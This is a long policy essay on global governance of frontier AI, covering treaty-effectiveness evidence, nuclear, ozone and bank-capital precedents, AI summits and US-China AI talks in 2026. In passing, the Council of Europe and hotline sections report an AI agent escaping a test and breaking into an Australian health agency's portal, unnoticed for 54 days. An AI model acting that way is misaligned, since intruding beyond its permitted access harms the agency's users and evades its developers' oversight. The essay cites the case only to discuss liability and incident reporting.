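For most countries, leaving frontier AI to national law means letting the United States, China or the European Union set the rules. Barbados's parliament had no say in the American order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June. The country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the UN in September that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The United States would give up some of its freedom to act alone by joining a global body, but Barbados has much less of that freedom to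 lose and would gain a vote on the rules.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of a United Nations advisory body, counted the countries that took part in seven prominent AI initiatives. Of the UN's 193 members, seven were party to all of the initiatives and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. But no more than seven countries could have been party to all of them, because one was a statement by the G7, a club of seven rich democracies. The count also left out the UN's own work, including a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from its cultural agency, UNESCO, and two General Assembly resolutions. And taking part in a declaration does not necessarily give a country influence over American or Chinese developers.

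In 2026, the UN asked governments and others what they wanted from its new dialogue on AI, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Respondents chose to take part, so the results are not a poll of world opinion.

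The governments' ranking is a reason to doubt that a global body would concentrate on catastrophic risk. If each state had one vote, the majority might prefer to spend the budget on computing centres and training. Pakistan's foreign minister said that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

The two priorities overlap, though. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that AI systems are reaching many Asian countries before regulators there can evaluate them. They consider capacity the foundation of governance, and say that policymakers in the region are so busy keeping up with foreign technology that they have hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risk. A country that gets help training AI testers can also use them to check whether a model is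 dangerous.

### Could tyranny become permanent?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological progress continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what is forbidden, no mechanism reliably solves high-stakes problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people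 or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

Very strict policing within each country might deal with a bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen, but not with a weapon that gives an advantage to the state that strikes first. Bostrom mentions AI as one technology that might produce such a weapon. If a single person could easily cause a pandemic that killed billions, he thinks the world would need both strict policing and a global authority to impose it, because one state's refusal to police its people would endanger everyone. Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, since global institutions take years to build. But Bostrom regards his "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an open question and does not conclude that the world should build such an authority. He warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group took over a world government, it might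 never allow experiments with anything better.

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is mainly about the danger of a totalitarian world government. He argues that failure did not end the totalitarian regimes in the Soviet Union and China. Stalin and Mao starved millions and still ruled until they died. The regimes softened under later leaders, who could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons by cutting itself off, but then it falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no freer neighbours and no rivals, so it might last indefinitely.

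Caplan guessed at a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. He admits these figures involve a lot of guesswork.

Somin argues that even a small yearly risk of a democratic world government becoming a dictatorship adds up over time. He supposes that the risk is 1% a year and puts the risk over a century at 37%, but 37% is the chance that the government would remain democratic (0.99^100). The risk of dictatorship would be 63%, which makes his argument stronger, though the 1% is only an assumption.

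Bostrom argued against Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from global tyranny better than the present system does. He also suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the others. Caplan doubted that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. The short American lead over China supports him so far, but a country whose AI greatly sped up its own research might pull away from the rest. A global limit on AI development could then prevent a tyranny instead of creating one.

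Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is without global governance. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he did not think humanity was doomed. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause.

If permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe that a world government would prevent, Caplan's numbers imply that merging all countries into one would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 25 percentage points. An AI agency that left every country independent could be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction. If it had a 2% chance of growing into a world state, it would add about half a percentage point to the risk of tyranny.

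Caplan thinks a global body could grow beyond its original purpose. He imagines a global environmental agency that ends up running much of its members' domestic policy because the environment affects the whole economy. The danger would be greater with an AI agency that interviewed researchers and inspected small computer clusters than with one that only audited national regulators.

### Who would control the body?

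A single global regulator would let companies focus their lobbying on one body. Cihon and colleagues cite the undue influence of companies in the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. AI companies already take part in international forums. In July 2026, a UN agency helped to launch a commission that brings heads of state together with executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Brookings. The commission's priority is getting people online rather than regulating AI, but a global regulator would probably depend on the same companies for technical knowledge.

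Powerful states could also dominate a single global body. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO may owe much of their power to American support.

However, powerful states and companies also benefit from having many bodies, because they can afford to send people to all of them. In July 2026, the UN dialogue and two other UN meetings on digital technology overlapped in Geneva, and China's AI conference opened in Shanghai a week later. A foreign ministry with two AI specialists would have struggled to follow them all. Powerful states can also move an issue to another body if they dislike a decision, as rich countries did with intellectual property despite poorer countries' objections. A single body with fair voting rules might make this harder.

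### What better design could fix

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of AI issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and wanted researchers to monitor whether the existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps. They wrote in 2020 that international law did not clearly cover cyberwarfare that uses AI or machines that outperform people at every task.

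Better design could weaken several of the objections to a global body. Rules that expire unless members renew them are less likely to go out of date. A mandate limited to catastrophic risks from frontier models would make it harder for the body to take over other areas of policy. Limits on industry funding and on the number of company representatives would reduce the risk of capture. Somin's objections don't rule out international rules of this kind, since he praises the Montreal Protocol and the WTO and recommends agreements among a few major powers.

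These remedies have drawbacks. An expiry date lets a large state demand concessions at every renewal. A right to withdraw protects members from an oppressive agency, but it also lets a state leave just when its own AI project becomes most dangerous.

Other objections apply to any global rule, however good the body that sets it. The states that matter most have to consent, some societies will live with more or less risk than they would have chosen, and if the rule binds every country, its effects can't be compared with those in a country without it. These are strong reasons to keep a rule on AI in hiring national, since a bad one mainly hurts the country that adopts it. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a global rule on securing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because one country's mistake could kill people in all the others.

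## How well have earlier international agreements worked?

Governments have made agreements about weapons, pollution and banking for decades, and researchers have tried to measure whether they worked. Outside trade and finance, the agreements have worked poorly on average. But a few have achieved a great deal, and their histories suggest what an agreement on advanced AI would need.

### What 224 evaluations found

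For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for their results to be pooled.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If members of a treaty cut pollution by 6 percentage points more than other countries, with a standard error of 2, Z is 3. A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

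Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman cite the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

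Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them. In an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than five or so. That is encouraging for people who want to start with the United States and China.

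The treaties' effects were largest around the time of signing. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, an article by Hoffman, reports much smaller effects after ratification and none from entry into force. Hoffman thinks the negotiations change behaviour. But governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change, so some of the apparent effect may come from those earlier decisions.

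This problem affects all research on whether treaties work, because countries choose which treaties to join. A government that doesn't torture prisoners can sign a treaty against torture without changing its behavior, and the treaty then looks effective. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this selection is a problem, but argue that a treaty can both attract governments that already meant to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds. The same problem arises with enforcement, since governments may agree to penalties mainly when they don't expect to face them.

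The method has other limits. Z-statistics show how sure researchers can be that an effect exists, not how large it is. Researchers may also fail to find an effect because the data were too weak to show one. When every country joins a treaty, as with the ozone layer treaty, there are no countries outside it left for comparison.

The synthesis also left out agreements between two countries, where inspections have had some of their best results. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, reports that on-site inspections played a crucial part in the success of the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Inspecting data centres could therefore still be useful despite the synthesis's weak results for oversight, though those results suggest that inspectors achieve little if nothing happens after they find a violation.

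### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over once a system of international control was working. According to Williams (2005), the American delegate Bernard Baruch told a new UN commission on 14 June that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Under his plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs before the control system was set up.

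The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think there were more than enough causes for the talks to fail. The two powers had incompatible goals around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up hope of an agreement.

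Much of the dispute was over the order of the steps. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its project and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. China has a similar reason to distrust a plan that would slow AI down while preserving the American lead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, was less ambitious. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being. The others promised never to build any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* explains, the five would help them with peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", but almost every country eventually joined, with India, Pakistan and Israel the main exceptions.

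In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the treaty. American pressure and protection helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes, and many other members may never have wanted a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with varying results and discusses whether statistics can settle the question at all.

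The inspections have had failures too. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the agency obtained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* says that the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection and the response all help make an arms agreement viable. In North Korea, the response failed. Inspectors found discrepancies in the country's plutonium records in 1992, but years of talks and sanctions did not stop it from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

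The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done least to restrain the countries with the most weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors mainly regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted anything as invasive. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025, but they did so through their own decisions and treaties with each other. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

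In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed for the third time in a row to agree on a review of the treaty (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Goodman (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026) blames a deadlock over Iran. The treaty's obligations remain in force, but an AI agreement modelled on it would still leave the United States and China free to race each other.

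### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Members first planned to halve CFC use, then tightened the agreement several times. All 193 UN members have since joined. *Lessons for COP30* reports a 98% reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals.

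IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* reports an estimate that the Montreal Protocol and the Vienna Convention, which it builds on, will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths by 2100 in the United States alone. These figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the agreements.

The United States had a strong reason to control CFCs whatever other countries did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols cites a government estimate that CFC controls would cost the country $21 billion. They would bring Americans benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and $1.4 trillion if none did, according to the estimate.

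For poorer countries, the benefits of giving up CFCs were more distant and the costs more pressing, so the Montreal Protocol changed their incentives. Members may not trade in CFCs with non-members, and this pressure to join grows with the membership (Barrett, 2024). A hypothetical country that saves $60 million a year by staying out, but loses $1 million in trade for every member, would stay out when there are 30 members. With 100 members, it would lose $40 million more than it saves, so it would join and add to the pressure on the rest.

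Poorer countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits. Representatives of sixty countries, by Gallagher's count, met in London in June 1990, where members agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol much cheaper to carry out. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. But in March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a worldwide rule meant that competitors could not undercut it by selling CFCs. A 2024 study of several pollutants, summarised in Plymouth Marine Laboratory's *Key considerations identified for the development of an effective global plastics treaty* (2024), also found that the availability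 of substitutes was one of the main drivers of strict regulation.

Violations of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, can be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Nobody had to enter a factory to discover the violation. A monitoring station in another country could not detect a secret AI training run in the same way, because the run releases heat but nothing that would show a forbidden model was being trained.

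### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. It now has almost 190 members but no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it was expanding its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin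 admitted the truth in 1992.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. According to some former insiders, Soviet officials never believed that it had done so. If so, the Biological Weapons Convention failed the way an assurance game fails, because each side could promise to stop but had no way to reassure the other that it had.

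From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of inspections. The United States rejected the result, arguing that it would miss cheating and expose military and commercial secrets. Cheating is hard to detect because the same fermenting tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors in AI data centres would face a similar problem.

Outside nuclear arms control, few major agreements have required verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

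The lack of inspections also matters for one of the main dangers from AI, that a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order could make such a design harder to use by screening their orders for the genes of dangerous pathogens. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for requiring this screening and would need only a clarification. But it predicts that agreement on new obligations would be hard to reach in the current political climate.

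### Bank capital

The Basel accords are international agreements on bank regulation, but they are not treaties, and no court can enforce them. In 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and caused losses abroad, the central banks of the main financial powers set up a committee in Basel. In 1988 the committee's 12 countries agreed on a minimum level of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything.

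Regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital but feared the banks would lose business to foreign competitors. Suppose capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than deposits. If the law requires 8 of capital for every 100 the bank lends, the extra cost is 0.8 a year. A foreign bank that needs only 4 pays 0.4 and can offer cheaper loans. A common minimum of 8 removes that advantage, although each country can still require more.

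Countries agreed to the Basel Accord on bank capital only after pressure from the United States and Britain. In the 1980s, Japanese banks with little capital were winning business from American ones, and Congress wanted stricter rules that wouldn't drive more business away. In January 1987, the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. Other countries saw that their banks might have to meet it in New York and London, and they agreed on a common version by the end of the year. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the accord was more an American attempt to shift costs onto Japanese banks than a solution to a shared problem. Both explanations could be true, and an AI agreement that leading companies support may likewise address a shared risk while shifting costs onto their competitors.

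More than 100 countries eventually adopted the bank capital standard set by the 1988 Basel Accord. A 1999 review for the Basel Committee found that the average capital ratio of large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Investors and national regulators were also pressing banks to hold more capital, so the accord probably caused only part of the rise.

Banks also learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safer. The accord required them to hold capital equal to 8% of their loans to ordinary companies, 4% of home loans and nothing for loans to the governments of rich countries. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer assets classed as safe and to repackage loans so that they needed less capital. The British bank Northern Rock comfortably met its requirements in the summer of 2007, but by September its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

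After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee raised its standard for bank capital and began to review whether members had adopted it properly. In 2014 it judged the European Union's version "materially non-compliant", but it could not impose a penalty. Concerns about competitiveness have also returned. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the latest rules to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do.

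The Basel accord's most useful feature for AI is that it started with a few countries and used access to their markets to bring in the rest. A common minimum for testing or for waits between models could start the same way. But regulators had an agreed, if imperfect, way to calculate a bank's capital, and they have no comparable way to measure the safety of a frontier model. A developer could also tune its models to pass the required tests, much as banks rearranged their loans to meet the capital rules.

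### Do the same conditions hold for advanced AI?

According to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, Hoffman and Røttingen (2015) thought that treaties with social aims need incentives that match governments' interests, institutions that promote compliance or punish violations, and well-funded groups that push for action. The four cases suggest a more specific list.

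| Condition | Nuclear weapons (NPT) | Ozone | Biological weapons | Bank capital | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | Fairly few large banks | Yes, for now |
| Visible inputs or results | Mostly | Yes, in the air | No | Yes, in accounts | Large sites only |
| A substitute | Allies' protection, for some | Yes | Nuclear weapons, for some | Not needed | For some uses |
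| A shared view of the danger | Largely | Yes, in time | Largely | Yes | No |
| Benefits for those who comply | Peaceful technology | Trade and money | Few | Access to markets | Little on offer so far |

The conditions that most favour an AI agreement are the small number of producers and the visibility of large data centres, though both advantages will shrink if dangerous models need fewer chips each year. Existing models and narrower systems are possible substitutes for dangerous models. A hospital, for example, could probably manage with a tool that reads scans but can't write malware. But a government that wants the strongest AI for its army has no substitute, and great powers have been least willing to give up this kind of technology.

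Governments disagree about the danger of advanced AI. Better evidence might change that, as it did for ozone depletion, but agreement on the danger isn't enough. The Baruch Plan, which proposed international control of atomic energy, failed even though governments recognized the danger of atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the negotiators of 1946 had just seen what those bombs did to two cities, whereas the risk of AI accidents is subtler and depends more on theory.

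Governments could change the benefits for complying sooner than the other conditions. The ozone fund paid poorer countries to switch to other chemicals, which did not help them make CFCs. China wants advanced chips most from an AI agreement, but these would also help it build the systems the agreement was meant to limit. The nuclear bargain had the same problem. Canada supplied India, which never joined the NPT, with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. Access to finished models, or to chips in data centres that both sides monitor, would be safer to offer but less attractive.

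### Where the comparison misleads

CFCs were useful but replaceable, and nuclear energy had little economic value in the 1940s. Companies, not governments, do most AI development, and they now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres. A limit on frontier AI would therefore cost far more than the $21 billion that the United States expected to spend on protecting the ozone layer. The benefit might be larger too, but it is much less certain, and voters would notice the cost first.

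AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its military value. A country that can destroy its enemy after suffering a surprise attack gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can agree to a limit without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Inspecting AI may also do more damage than counting missiles, because a cyber weapon loses much of its value once the other side knows about it, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out.

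The biggest practical difference between CFCs and AI models is that models can be copied. Factories had to keep producing CFCs to maintain the supply, so a ban on production gradually ended their use. A model's weights don't wear out, and making a thousand copies costs almost nothing. Chips are more like CFCs, since developers have to keep buying new ones.

A few differences from the nuclear case favour an agreement on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and had incompatible economic systems, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that their relations were much closer to zero-sum than those of the great powers today. A nuclear treaty also had to last indefinitely, since nobody expected to make the bomb safe, whereas a limit on AI might need to last only until developers know how to control more capable systems.

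Governments have little practice in writing the conditions under which a whole agreement would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out such conditions. The agreements mostly describe how a single state can leave. The NPT, for example, requires three months' notice, and a frontier model could be trained in that time.

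## What have governments agreed so far, and why not more?

Governments have made many agreements about AI since 2023, but none limits the training of frontier models or lets foreign inspectors into a data centre. Most commit a government only to support a report, attend a meeting or endorse a set of principles. The only treaty among them leaves out military AI. The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other about accidents.

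### Agreeing on the evidence

Governments agree more easily on who should study the risks than on what to do about them. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the first AI summit, held in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The report summarises evidence but does not recommend policies, so governments can support it without committing to any action.

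The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries, and they published their preliminary report in July 2026. The panel does not prescribe policy and covers only non-military uses of AI. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 voted in favour.

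The US government objected to the UN having this role at all. Its vote had little to do with protecting American firms from a burden, since the panel can't inspect a laboratory or slow a company down. The objection weakens the hope that shared evidence of danger might partly replace a treaty, because one of the governments in the AI race has rejected the body that the rest of the world chose to provide that evidence.

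### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

Since 2023, governments have also met at a series of AI summits, each with a different host and theme. None of the summit declarations is legally binding.

| Summit | Main result | Did the United States and China sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU warned that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm | Both |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety plans, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds | United States only |
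| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries endorsed "inclusive and sustainable" AI | China only |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Both |

Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, but for a different reason from the United States. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal enough with national security. The United States disliked the whole direction of the discussion, and Vice President JD Vance had just warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

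The summits gained signatories as they moved away from catastrophic risk. This looks like the trade-off in other treaties between how many countries sign and how much they commit to, though the change of US president explains part of it. The most useful result came from companies rather than governments. Several of the safety plans that American states and the EU now require began as promises companies made at the Seoul summit.

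The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to every member of the UN. The General Assembly set it up for governments to compare policies, not to negotiate rules. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary, and governments will meet again in New York in 2027. The Dialogue is still useful to a country that isn't invited to any other forum, because the country can put a complaint about a foreign developer on the record in front of the governments that could act on it.

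### Principles for developers

In October 2023, the G7 countries went beyond talk and told companies what they expected of them. They published 11 principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process after the city where the group had met that year. In the code, they ask developers to test models before and after release, report serious incidents, protect weights from theft and publish what their systems can and can't do.

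In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, began collecting reports from companies on how they follow the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to complete its questionnaire. Because every company answers the same questions, a regulator in Tokyo can compare their answers without writing a new form. But the companies describe their own work, nobody audits the answers, and a company that stops replying faces no penalty.

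The G20 followed with its Carolina Principles in September 2026. The group includes China, India and Brazil as well as the G7 countries, so its principles cover governments that had no part in the G7's Hiroshima process. But the G20 cannot make law, so each member decides whether to turn the principles into domestic rules.

### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. A country that signs is not bound until it ratifies. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

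The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Members must make sure that someone assesses the risks of AI systems, that people can find out when a system has affected their rights, and that they can challenge the result. For instance, if a Norwegian welfare office used AI to cut off a family's benefits, the family should be able to find out and appeal.

These rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the same rules or "address" the risks in some other way. This was a compromise with the United States, which had pushed for a treaty that would not automatically cover private firms. The compromise matters a great deal for frontier AI because private firms build it.

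The treaty also does not cover national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It exempts research and development until a system is ready for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. If an agent breaks out of a test, as in the Australian case, the developer could argue that the exemption applies. A victim could answer that breaking into a health agency's computers interferes with people's rights. Members will report to each other on what they have done, but no court can fine a member that does too little.

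The most binding agreement has the least to do with catastrophic risk, which may be why governments could negotiate it in under three years. It mostly commits them to do what their own constitutions already require.

### A pact about suppliers

Some governments have agreed more readily on who should have the technology than on how to make it safe. According to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories intend to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to strengthen supply chains among countries that trust each other.

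In principle, such a group could supply chips only to countries with safe laboratories, as Belfield proposed. But the declaration's stated purpose is to secure the supply chain, and Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important suppliers, are not on the list.

China saw the declaration as an attempt to exclude it. The next day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Three days later, Trump and Xi were to discuss how to work together to make AI safer.

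### How Washington and Beijing began to talk

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), China confirmed plans for a formal dialogue after the visit, and both sides were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

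The first round of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. Having trade officials handle AI is practical because they were already meeting regularly, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on safety.

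On 21 September, Bessent told CNBC that the US and China would set up an "incident line" and then try to agree on the leading dangers. His examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, were uncontrollable agents and hackers who don't work for any state. He held the companies responsible for runaway agents and said the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to."

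Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House later that week. The two governments published almost the same text. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, with the next exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same three points for China. The main difference was the name for the technology, which Trump now calls "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept its own (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

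On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods would let China learn how American laboratories look for dangerous abilities without learning how they build the models. The plan is modest but probably a sensible place to begin, because a test for whether a model helps with bioweapons protects both countries, whichever of them invents it.

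The channel's value depends on details that neither side has published. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked what counts as an incident and who would handle calls on each side. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would each call for a different official.

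A hotline between governments can also work only as fast as companies notice their own accidents and report them to their own governments. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Australian portal. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the Chinese might well have found the intruder first, and American officials would have had nothing to tell them when Chinese officials called. Getting companies to detect and report accidents is a matter for domestic law, though the United States relies mostly on voluntary promises for now.

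### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. News reports of the outcome were hard to reconcile. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported a deal on safety, while ANI reported that Trump had rejected global rules on the same day.

The participants' statements are a better guide. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's official account. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) covers Trump's press conference, and *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes interviews that Trump and Bessent gave after the trip.

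| Who and when | What he said about AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, to Trump, 19 November | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xinhua |
| Trump, to the summit, 19 November | The United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | ANI |
| Trump, to the press, 20 November | He and Xi will set up "joint guardrails, the two of us" | KJZZ |
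| Trump, to Fox News, after the summit | Both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" | Frudd |
| Bessent, to CNBC, 20 November | Both agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Frudd |

Trump opposes AI rules that many governments write together, but he is willing to make some with Xi. These positions are more consistent than the headlines suggest if one believes that only the United States and China matter in AI. They also resemble the argument that these two governments could bind nearly all frontier developers without waiting for 191 others.

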